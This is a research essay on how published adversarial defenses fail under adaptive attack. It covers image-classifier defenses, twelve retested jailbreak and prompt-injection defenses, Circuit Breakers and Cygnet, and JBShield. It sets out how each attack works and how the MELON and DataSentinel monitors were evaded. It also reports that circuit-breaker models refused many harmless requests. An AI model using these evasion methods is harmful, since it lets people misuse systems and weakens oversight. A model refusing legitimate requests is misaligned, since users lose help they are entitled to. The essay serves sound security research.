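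The cause was a bug in the code used to test Sabre. The code gave the attack an approximate gradient for Sabre's cleaning process, as testers do for steps such as rounding. The approximation was poor and weakened the attack, which worked better with the real gradient. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that correcting one line of the code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

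Diallo and Patras replied that their public code was incomplete and released a new version, which included a rounding step that the paper had not described. This time the test code had the opposite error, omitting the approximate gradient where rounding required one. Carlini changed one line and broke the defense again.

The developers then said the fix needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, six emails over six weeks produced neither code nor a description of the change, and an appeal to the conference's program chairs didn't help. Carlini published the essay on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month the developers supplied the code, with a patch of about 300 lines, and Carlini broke the patched defense by disabling one line.

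The developers first replied that the released code was incomplete, which was a reasonable explanation. Researchers often tidy their code before releasing it and may introduce mistakes, so breaking the public version doesn't prove that the original experiments were wrong. The developers also said they had left the extra component out of the paper for lack of space, because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that the paper should have described the component if Sabre needed it to be secure, and that otherwise the defense should have survived without it. The explanation about incomplete code became less convincing with each release, since two successive fixes failed after one-line changes to the test.

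The original claim still circulates. A website that summarizes conference talks has an AI-written review of the talk on Sabre by Diallo and Patras. The review calls Sabre "a genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" and does not mention the breaks. One such review is weak evidence of what researchers in the field believe, but it shows how a reader could come across the claim without the refutation.

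### Ensemble everything everywhere

The attackers made a serious mistake of their own in the third case. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) based its defense on a difference between human and machine vision. A person's eyes move constantly and see an object at varying sharpness, while a classifier usually gets one still image. The paper's classifier instead receives several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise and small shifts added.

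They also noticed that an attack that makes a network label a dog as a car often leaves the network's intermediate layers still detecting a dog. The defense takes a separate prediction from each of many layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or label dominates, then gives each label, for example, its third-highest score across the layers instead of its average, so an attacker can't decide the result by completely fooling one layer. The idea came from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

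Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best existing defenses by 5 and 9 points. Another reason for optimism was that attacks on their classifier tended to produce recognizable features of the target, such as cat-like shapes when the target was "cat", rather than the apparently random noise that attacks on most classifiers produce.

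#### The attackers' error

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the accuracy of the multi-resolution self-ensemble defense to near zero. Fort tried to reproduce the attack and found that it exceeded the limit on how much a pixel could change. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explains that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and the code applied the limit of 8/255 to the change from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. Changes over several rounds could therefore add up to more than 8/255.

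The attack applied its 8/255 limit to each round's change from the previous image, not to the total change from the original. In Fort's replication, the largest pixel change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and the full 20-round attack could reach 160/255. Changes that large are plainly visible and fall outside the threat model, so the result didn't refute the original claim.

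Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. The team then joined three researchers who had been testing the defense independently, and they released a corrected version under a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). They state on the first page that the earlier results were wrong, and they thank Fort for finding the bug. They also recommend saving the finished adversarial images and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the bug.

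#### The corrected result

The defense still lost most of its robustness when the attack stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the developers' public code and tested it on 100 pictures from each dataset.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Corrected adaptive attacks, best result | 10.9% | 13.6% |

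The AutoAttack figures match those in the developers' code repository, so the developers had reported the test honestly. The test was too weak for this defense because the defense's random changes and CrossMax rule caused gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by modifying the classifier so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the pictures. The recognizable shapes were also misleading, because many robust classifiers produce them but a weak classifier can too.

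Fort accepted that the defense is somewhat vulnerable but disputed how much. The retest hadn't used the larger models behind the highest published figures, because the developers had not released them. Fort ran a properly limited attack on a stronger version that combined all 54 layers of its network, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which is better than the retest's 13.6% but less than half of the 48% first claimed.

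Fort's more interesting objection is about what should count as a successful attack. The standard limit of 8/255 is based on the assumption that no change of that size alters what a person sees. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures altered by attacks, one of a house that the model now labeled a road and one of the sea that it now labeled a mountain. Choosing from a short list of labels, the audience mostly agreed with the model. It is hard to call the model's answer a mistake if people also see a road.

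This could mean that the standard measure underestimates the defense, but Fort showed only two pictures, and the short list of labels may have steered the audience. Zhang and colleagues found recognizable changes in some of their own adversarial pictures but not in others. To settle the question, someone would have to show people a large random sample of the successful attacks and count how often they choose the same label as the model.

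*Ensemble everything everywhere* was a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. Its entry on the conference website still gives the 72% and 48% figures, with no note about the retest.

### Why broken papers go uncorrected

By 2024, Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones, but he didn't say how many of the papers had been corrected.

A correction may be missing because journals and conferences usually retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and a later break may involve neither. This explanation fits Ensemble everything everywhere well, since its AutoAttack scores were real measurements that a stronger attack showed to be weaker evidence of robustness than they seemed. It doesn't fit Sabre, whose published figures came from a faulty test, the kind of error that corrections are meant to fix. It partly fits AI-Guardian, whose developers made an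 honest but wrong assumption about the secret but also published results that were obviously impossible.

Carlini partly blames peer review. Reviewers are volunteers with little time and rarely run attacks themselves. Running a stronger attack would have helped with Ensemble everything everywhere, whose reported accuracy was high but plausible. For AI-Guardian and Sabre, reviewers only had to notice the impossible numbers in the graphs. Carlini suspects that people underestimate how hard these defenses are to build and so aren't skeptical enough of surprising claims. Poor reviewing explains why weak papers get accepted, but it doesn't explain why they remain uncorrected after someone breaks them.

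Researchers also have little incentive to break other people's defenses. A break usually applies known techniques, so it earns less credit than a new idea, and it can make enemies. Several people whom Carlini respects advised against publishing the essay on Sabre. Carlini estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could do this work, yet Carlini broke both IEEE S&P defenses. In the essay, Carlini offers dinner to whoever first breaks the next such defense at a top security conference. Ensemble everything everywhere is an exception. Two teams independently tested it within months, perhaps because it claimed to beat the best existing defenses.

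More breaks would not necessarily lead to more corrections, because an outsider who breaks a defense can't edit the original paper. Only its authors or the venue can, and the authors have little to gain from drawing attention to a failure. Zhang and colleagues controlled their paper, so they could correct their mistake within weeks by posting a new version with a notice at the top. AI-Guardian's developers conceded the break just as readily, but their acknowledgement appears in Carlini's paper, where someone reading only the original would not find it.

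## Twelve language-model defenses retested in 2025

The first defenses against jailbreaks appeared in 2023 and borrowed ideas from image classifiers. They stopped the attack they were designed to counter but did much worse against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a retest of twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and broke all of them fully or substantially.

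### Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM

In July 2023, researchers published GCG, an automated attack that appends a string of apparently random characters to a forbidden request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested several simple defenses against it, including perplexity filters and paraphrasing.

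A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model rates as very improbable. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × [log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))].

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of 1/10,000, as might happen in a random string, the perplexity is 10,000.

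On five small models, the filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a stricter version that checked ten tokens at a time rejected about 9%. Jain and colleagues then adjusted GCG to keep perplexity low, but had difficulty producing a string that was both probable and effective. A version with a shorter string still got past the stricter filter 32% of the time.

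Paraphrasing uses a second model to rewrite the prompt before the main model answers it. The rewritten prompt usually keeps the request but drops the attack string. On Vicuna-7B, this cut the GCG attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack. On Alpaca-7B, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing can therefore only restore a model's existing tendency to refuse. It also reduced the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15%.

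In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted randomized smoothing, the method behind many certified image classifiers. They had noticed that GCG strings usually stop working when a few of their characters change. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and gets a response to each copy. A separate program classifies each response as jailbroken or not. If more than half are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one that isn't.

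Suppose there are five copies, and the random changes disable the attack in each copy with probability α = 0.8, independently of the others. The defense works if at least three copies are safe, which has probability

10α³(1 − α)² + 5α⁴(1 − α) + α⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If random changes disable an attack 80% of the time, voting across several altered copies lowers its success rate from 20% for a single copy to about 6%. But a jailbreak in plain English may survive a few typos. If the changes disable it only 30% of the time, voting raises its success rate from 70% to 84%. Voting therefore helps only when the changes disable an attack more than half the time, and below that it makes the attack more likely to succeed.

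In its published results, SmoothLLM cut the GCG attack's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to write readable prompts, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though the reduction was much larger on GPT-3.5.

Robey and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG, but it still searched for fragile strings, which stop working when enough characters change. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that attacks are fragile in this way. Randomized smoothing for images needs no such assumption. SmoothLLM also needs a separate response for each altered copy of a prompt, and it can reduce accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

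Later tests showed that it was wrong to assume attacks always look like gibberish. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter perfectly separated known attack strings from natural prompts, but an adaptive attack produced strings with lower perplexity than the natural prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks against Google's models but poorly on readable ones.

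### The twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that cover a wide range of techniques. They tested two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection.

Three of the twelve work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so the model can tell it apart from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reported that Spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a variation of the same attack, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text.

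RPO adds an optimized string to every prompt. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) reported attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2, and described RPO as "resistant to adaptive attacks".

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The first three filters are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is proprietary.

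The last two defenses rely on information that the attacker is not supposed to have. DataSentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the outside text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains instructions that it followed instead. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained this model to be especially likely to follow such instructions, which makes it a more sensitive detector. They reported that it missed at most 7% of attacks from nine existing methods and raised almost no false alarms. They also tested three adaptive attacks and reported that it remained highly effective as long as the attacker's task differed from the user's.

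MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the outside text, so MELON stops it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported an average attack success rate of 0.24% on GPT-4o against four fixed attack templates.

### Attackers, budgets and judging

The team tested each defense with whichever of its attacks seemed most likely to work. Depending on the defense, the attackers could see the model's internals, its output probabilities or only its finished text.

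Most of the automated attacks used a language model to propose an input, scored the defended system's response, and used the score to improve the next input. One version, a search attack, could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel planning while an attacker tries to redirect it. The search attack's success rate is measured per scenario, not per attempt. Another version used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model during the attack, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target.

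AgentDojo automatically checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The researchers used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark for jailbreaks. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. In a test of StruQ, for example, one attacker raised its score in a way unrelated to the strength of the defense.

More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Each defense appeared alongside an undefended version of the same task, and the organizers did not tell participants that defenses might be present. After each attempt, participants could see what the agent did and try again. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, and human judges settled appeals.

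Human participants collectively beat every challenge. The search attack was run on 29 of these combinations of task, model and defense and succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the participants, since up to several hundred people tried each challenge and the search attack had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

### Results

The table gives attack success rates before and during the retest. The earlier figures come from the defenses' developers, except those marked "rerun", which Nasr and colleagues measured with one fixed AgentDojo attack. Unless the table names another model, the retest figures for filters and for prompting defenses against injection are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

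| Defense | Earlier figure | Retested figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Below 2% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% (rerun) | 95% |
| RPO | 6% on GPT-4, 0% on Llama 2 | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | — | 100% |
| StruQ | — | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% (rerun) | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% (rerun) | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% (rerun) | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% (rerun) | 90% |
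| DataSentinel | Missed at most 7% of attacks | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | 1.27% on Llama 3.3 70B | 95% on Llama 3.3 70B |

The reruns show that a fixed attack's low success rate is weak evidence that a defense works. The fixed attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, so the 28% rate with Model Armor was hardly an improvement. The same attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defense, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added a useless defense to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the fixed attack could truthfully report a success rate of zero.

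The results also depend heavily on the underlying model. The search attack's success rate was at least 89% against most defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini it ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI Detector. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the GPT-5 Mini figures, but they didn't test this.

PIGuard was the most robust of the filters, but the model completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defense and 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI Detector. PIGuard's robustness may come partly from blocking so much, and a version that blocked little enough to be practical might be less robust.

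Hines and colleagues described three variants of Spotlighting, and Nasr and colleagues describe testing the one that puts special markers around a block of text. In the original experiments, these markers only halved the attack success rate, from about 60%. Hines and colleagues recommended against this variant and warned that an attacker who knew the system prompt could easily defeat it. Their figure of below 2% came from stronger variants that alter the outside text throughout. The retest therefore confirms their warning but does not show how well the recommended variants would do.

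MELON's failure is more serious because its developers had offered a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers a version that repeats the check with n different neutral tasks and averages how similar the agent's actions are to those in the real run. If the average similarity under attack is expected to be μ, and the alarm sounds above a threshold θ, then the chance of missing an attack is at most

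exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.0003. But the formula assumes that the checks are independent, even though the same hidden text affects all of them. It also assumes that μ is above θ, meaning that attacks usually make the runs look alike. An adaptive attacker looks for text that makes the runs look different, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Using such text, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without information about how MELON works, and in 95% with it.

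### Comparison with image-classifier testing

Nasr and colleagues call adaptive testing of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than image-classifier testing was a decade earlier. They criticize researchers for reusing fixed sets of old attacks and for running general-purpose attacks such as GCG without adapting them to the defense.

Both habits are common, but image researchers had them too and still rarely ran adaptive tests in 2017, so the two fields look about equally weak on this point at the same stage. Some developers of language-model defenses tested more rigorously. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested DataSentinel against an attacker who knew everything except the secret key.

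Language-model researchers also lack an automated attack as dependable as those for images. The team's search attack did worse than its human participants, whereas simple algorithms are far better than people at finding adversarial images. This puts language-model testing at a disadvantage to image testing today, but image researchers had nothing like AutoAttack, their current standard suite of attacks, in 2015 either. It was released in 2020.

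The comparison is most convincing for the limits on an attack. Jain and colleagues pointed out that the usual cap on the size of a change makes little sense for prompts, because nobody checks whether a prompt looks unchanged. An attacker can write anything that fits in the model's input. This makes exaggerated claims harder to spot, because there is no equivalent for prompts of the impossible numbers that exposed AI-Guardian and Sabre.

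"Strictly worse" is therefore too strong a judgment of how carefully researchers test. But weak tests of language-model defenses are harder to recognize, and researchers still publish them. In November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman, in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested four defenses, including paraphrasing and a perplexity filter, on 20 fixed prompts. Their best result came from a system prompt reminding the model to refuse harmful requests, which cut attack success from 50% to 10% on one model. They call the result provisional because their scoring program counted some refusals containing a curly apostrophe as successful attacks.

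### Objections to the retest

The search attack was limited to 800 queries, few by the standards of earlier tests, which weakens the objection that almost any defense will fail against an attacker with enough resources. GCG typically makes about 256,000 queries to produce one string, according to Robey and colleagues, and SmoothLLM still withstood it. The new attacks seem to have succeeded mainly because they used readable language and adapted to the defense's responses. However, the search attack also needed a strong language model to write each new attempt, so the number of queries doesn't capture all the resources it used.

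A better objection is that the search attack went beyond MELON's stated threat model. Zhu and colleagues had assumed that an attacker could plant text in a website or email but couldn't see the agent's inputs or outputs, whereas the search attack received feedback from the defended agent. But a criminal could often buy access to the same product and practice on it before attacking anyone else. The retest is strong evidence about that kind of attacker and weaker evidence about someone who sends a single email without practicing.

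Some of the defenses were also meant to be used as one part of a larger system. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in this role and can stop unsophisticated attacks. They tested some combinations by running the filters and MELON on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, as well as on the ordinary model. The search attack succeeded in 61% to 99% of scenarios on the ordinary model and 64% to 95% on MetaSecAlign, so the extra training barely changed the final outcome. It did slow the attack: depending on the filter, the median number of queries before the first success was two to six times higher on MetaSecAlign, though it never exceeded 93.

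Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defense is useful even if it only makes attacks require more computation, and proposed limiting attackers by their computing budget instead of by the size of their changes. Nasr and colleagues give no credit to a defense that only delays attacks modestly.

By Jain and colleagues' standard, the results are mixed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. The medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effect of the stronger defenses. In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 250 tries on average instead of 9, which could matter if failed attempts raise an alarm. But on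 GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share was slightly higher with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%). Differences in who attempted each challenge could explain some of this variation.

The retest shows that four common approaches are weak, but not that every approach is. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles on its plan before reading any outside text. The attacks would almost always have failed against such systems in the chosen scenarios, because hidden text can't change a plan that already exists. These systems suit fewer tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

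### Commercial use and later tests

At least one of the twelve defenses, Google Cloud's Model Armor, is a commercial product. Several members of the team that broke it work at Google. Nasr and colleagues report no responses from the defenses' developers, unlike Tramèr and colleagues in their 2020 retest.

The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, and other researchers have begun to use its methods. A later revision of *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injections, added a small adaptive test. For one of the paper's detectors, the test compares twenty known attacks with versions reworded to avoid the terms on the detector's list. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a standard procedure for testing newer defenses that check an agent's actions instead of its inputs. In June 2026, the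 paper described those defenses' ability to survive a strong adaptive attack as unknown.

Adaptive tests still vary widely in strength. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attacker who knows the defense up to 10 rounds of queries, far fewer than the 800 in the search attack. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for agents, uses a version of that search attack. Its developers optimized the attack against their own system, then used the resulting attacks to test rival defenses. They acknowledge that this may make the rivals look more robust than they are, since an attacker would normally adapt to each one.

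## Circuit breakers, from paper to product

Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defenses in the 2025 retest, had failed tests by outsiders a year earlier. Its developers published the method in June 2024, and in July their company, Gray Swan, launched a model built with it. By the end of August, outside researchers had broken the method with a stronger version of one of the paper's own attacks, and human testers had broken it by chatting with the model.

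### How the method works

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker looks for a wording that doesn't trigger the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried instead to interrupt the model as it produces a harmful answer. Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads and writes into lists of numbers, called representations. The team reasoned that a harmful answer depends on much the same representations whatever prompt led to it, so a developer who disrupted them would not need to predict the attack.

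The developer first collects two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, which makes its harmful representations hard to reach, so for that model Zou and colleagues removed the requests and kept only the answers. They also added correct refusals to the harmless set so that training would preserve them.

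Training compares the original model with a copy that has a small number of adjustable parameters. Let r(x) be the original model's representation of a text x, and r′(x) the copy's. For a harmful text x_s, the loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(r(x_s), r′(x_s))).

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering this loss turns the harmful representation away from its original direction, and the maximum with zero removes any reward for turning it past a right angle. For a harmless text x_r, the loss is the distance between the two representations:

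L_r = ‖r(x_r) − r′(x_r)‖.

Lowering it holds the harmless representation in place. If representations had only two numbers, training might move a harmful text from (3, 0) to (0, 3) but leave a harmless one at (2, 1). At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_s + α(t/2T) × L_r,

where α is a constant. All the weight is on disrupting harmful text at first, and the two terms have equal weight by the end. When the finished model starts a harmful answer, its output often turns into gibberish.

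### The original claim

Zou and colleagues applied the method to two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also combined it with other techniques in a version of Llama 3 called Cygnet. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that each version of Llama 3 complied with.

| Attack | Llama 3 | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
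| PAIR (readable prompts) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GCG (random-looking strings) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Prefilling (the attacker starts the model's answer) | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Embedding attack (the attacker alters numbers inside the model) | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Average of all ten settings | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The circuit-breaker model scored almost the same as the original on general ability, but it refused 6.2% of harmless prompts from a collection of real conversations, compared with 2.2% for the original.

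According to the paper's abstract, the method prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". According to the introduction, it is "attack-agnostic", and attacks on the model's internals are "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". The conclusion contains a narrower claim, of dramatic improvement only "for single-turn conversations that we focus on", meaning conversations with one request and one answer.

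The attacks were unseen in that the developers had not trained the model on them, but the developers had chosen the training settings using fixed attack examples from the same benchmark. The method also depends on which harms the training data covers. Models trained on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, often did worse on others.

Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler check that monitors the model's internal representations and stops the answer if they look harmful. On Llama 3, it reduced the average attack success rate across five settings from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attackers in this test did not know about the check. Anthropic later included low-compute checks of this kind in its deployed classifiers.

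### Outside tests in 2024

#### A stronger version of the paper's own attack

A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an embedding attack, the attacker adjusts these numbers directly, which requires a copy of the model. The paper's attack could change the numbers by any amount, so its success rate of only 9.6% suggested that it was weak, as in the image-classifier tests.

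Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three small changes to the test. Changing the optimizer and starting point raised the attack's success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3, and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. When they also generated up to 20 responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

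The last increase comes partly from the more generous count, which is fair for an attacker who has downloaded the model and can generate as many answers as they like. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the defense gave no measurable protection against it.

This result falls within the original claim, because Zou and colleagues had tested the same kind of attack and cited their results as evidence of robustness. They had also called the threat model unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler agreed for proprietary models, whose users can only send text, but the threat model is realistic for the two models that Zou's team released for download. Zou and colleagues helped with the retest.

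#### Harmless prompts and narrow attacks

In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found a larger side effect than the circuit breakers paper had reported. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. In an online discussion of the work, one of the two researchers said the model had refused when asked for help with a severe case of Covid "without breaking the law".

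OR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmless prompts that look harmful. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so the benchmark exaggerates how many more refusals they would see. The result is still relevant to the robustness claim, because some of the apparent robustness may come from the model refusing more often in general.

Thompson and Sklar also noted that the optimized attacks in the original tests all tried to make the model begin its answer in a similar way. When they aimed for a different beginning, the attack worked on the one example they reported. That example is enough to show that the model can fail, but as a commenter pointed out, it is weak evidence of how much harder the defense makes an attacker's job.

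#### Human testers

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used experienced human attackers at the data company Scale AI. The attackers could only chat with the model, but over several turns. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had up to 30 minutes. Another person and a language model then checked the successes.

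Human attackers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, while at least one of six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%. Against Cygnet, human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, whereas the text attacks in the original paper all had a success rate of zero. Cygnet looked stronger than the simpler model in automated tests but did worse against people. Successful attacks on Cygnet took 16.5 minutes on average.

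Li and colleagues published 537 successful attack conversations from their tests of these and other defenses. They warn against comparing the human and automated success rates directly, because the human attackers had several turns and the automated attacks had one. Some of the automated attacks could also use the model's internals, which the human attackers could not see.

The original paper excluded multi-turn conversations from its claim in the conclusion, but not in the abstract. Most of these jailbreaks therefore refute the abstract's claim but not the conclusion's. About 8% of the successful conversations needed only one turn, which the conclusion's claim does cover, but that figure combines all the defenses tested on these requests. The distinction hardly matters to anyone running a chatbot, since users can send more than one message.

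Li and colleagues told the defenses' developers about the results before publishing them. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2024 version of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* still contains the phrase "powerful unseen attacks".

### Cygnet and Gray Swan's later products

Gray Swan launched publicly on July 16, 2024 with two products, Cygnet and Shade, the automated attacker that Anthropic later used to test Claude Fable 5.1 (Gray Swan, 2024). People could try Cygnet for free in a chat window or pay to use it in their own software. On the product page, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, Gray Swan advertises "unparalleled safety and security" but also warns that no existing model can guarantee absolute safety. The page does not name any customers or mention circuit breakers, so the link between Cygnet and that method comes from the research paper.

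Cygnet's chat window added a useful safeguard to the bare model by ending the conversation when a circuit breaker was triggered. The paid interface let the user continue. Scale AI's attackers used the paid interface, but the 70.4% figure counts only successes before a circuit breaker was triggered. Including later successes raises it to 77.5%.

Gray Swan invited everyone to test Cygnet. A commenter in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* claimed that someone had jailbroken it in three hours, linking to a social media post as evidence. The Scale AI study is better evidence because it used a fixed set of requests and checked the answers. Gray Swan also runs public contests, but the 2025 contests announced in its *Latest News* focused on AI agents and models' reasoning, so they did not directly test Cygnet as a chatbot.

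By 2026 Gray Swan was promoting different products, including Shade and Cygnal. Its documentation describes Cygnal as a service that checks an AI application's requests and responses against the customer's rules. Cygnal "classifies and blocks" harmful inputs and outputs, but that description doesn't establish whether it uses circuit breakers. In a 2026 funding announcement, Gray Swan presented itself as a leading security evaluator, cited in 11 recent system cards for frontier models. Cygnet is the last commercial product that public sources clearly link to circuit breakers, and the number of customers who used it is unknown.

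### JBShield and its 2026 retest

Other researchers continued to build defenses on internal representations. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and checks each prompt for two signals. The "toxic" signal is the main difference between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak" signal is the main difference between those of jailbreaks and plainly worded harmful requests. If both signals exceed their thresholds, JBShield flags the prompt, then strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal so that the model treats the prompt as harmful and answers safely.

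Zhang and colleagues reported that JBShield reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across five models and nine attacks. But on two of the models, it wrongly flagged about 81% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

The developers also ran three adaptive attacks designed to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. All three had a 0% success rate on Llama 3, and the highest rate on any model was 18%. The paper gives an average of 0.4% for the attack that reached 18%, but the five figures in its table average 3.6%. The developers concluded that the tests showed JBShield's "resilience in real-world scenarios".

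#### The adaptive retest

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) retested JBShield on Llama 3 with an attacker who fully understood the defense. Their first attack tried only to stop the model from refusing. It succeeded 6.1% of the time because JBShield detected nearly every prompt. This result alone would have largely confirmed the original claim.

JBShield's weakness was that it required both signals, so an attacker needed to hide only one. The final attack hid the toxic signal, while the jailbreak signal remained active in every prompt. It succeeded on 47 of 100 requests against the detector and 27 of 100 against the version that also adjusts the signals. Excluding the 12 requests for which the attack produced no usable prompt, its success rates were 53.4% and 30.7%.

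The original claim covered this threat model, since Zhang and colleagues had also tested attackers who targeted both signals. They did not describe their attack in enough detail for Derya and Sunar to reproduce it, so it is unclear why the attack scored zero. The retest covers one model and one family of attacks, so it does not show how well JBShield would work on other models or against other attacks.

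#### The proposed repair

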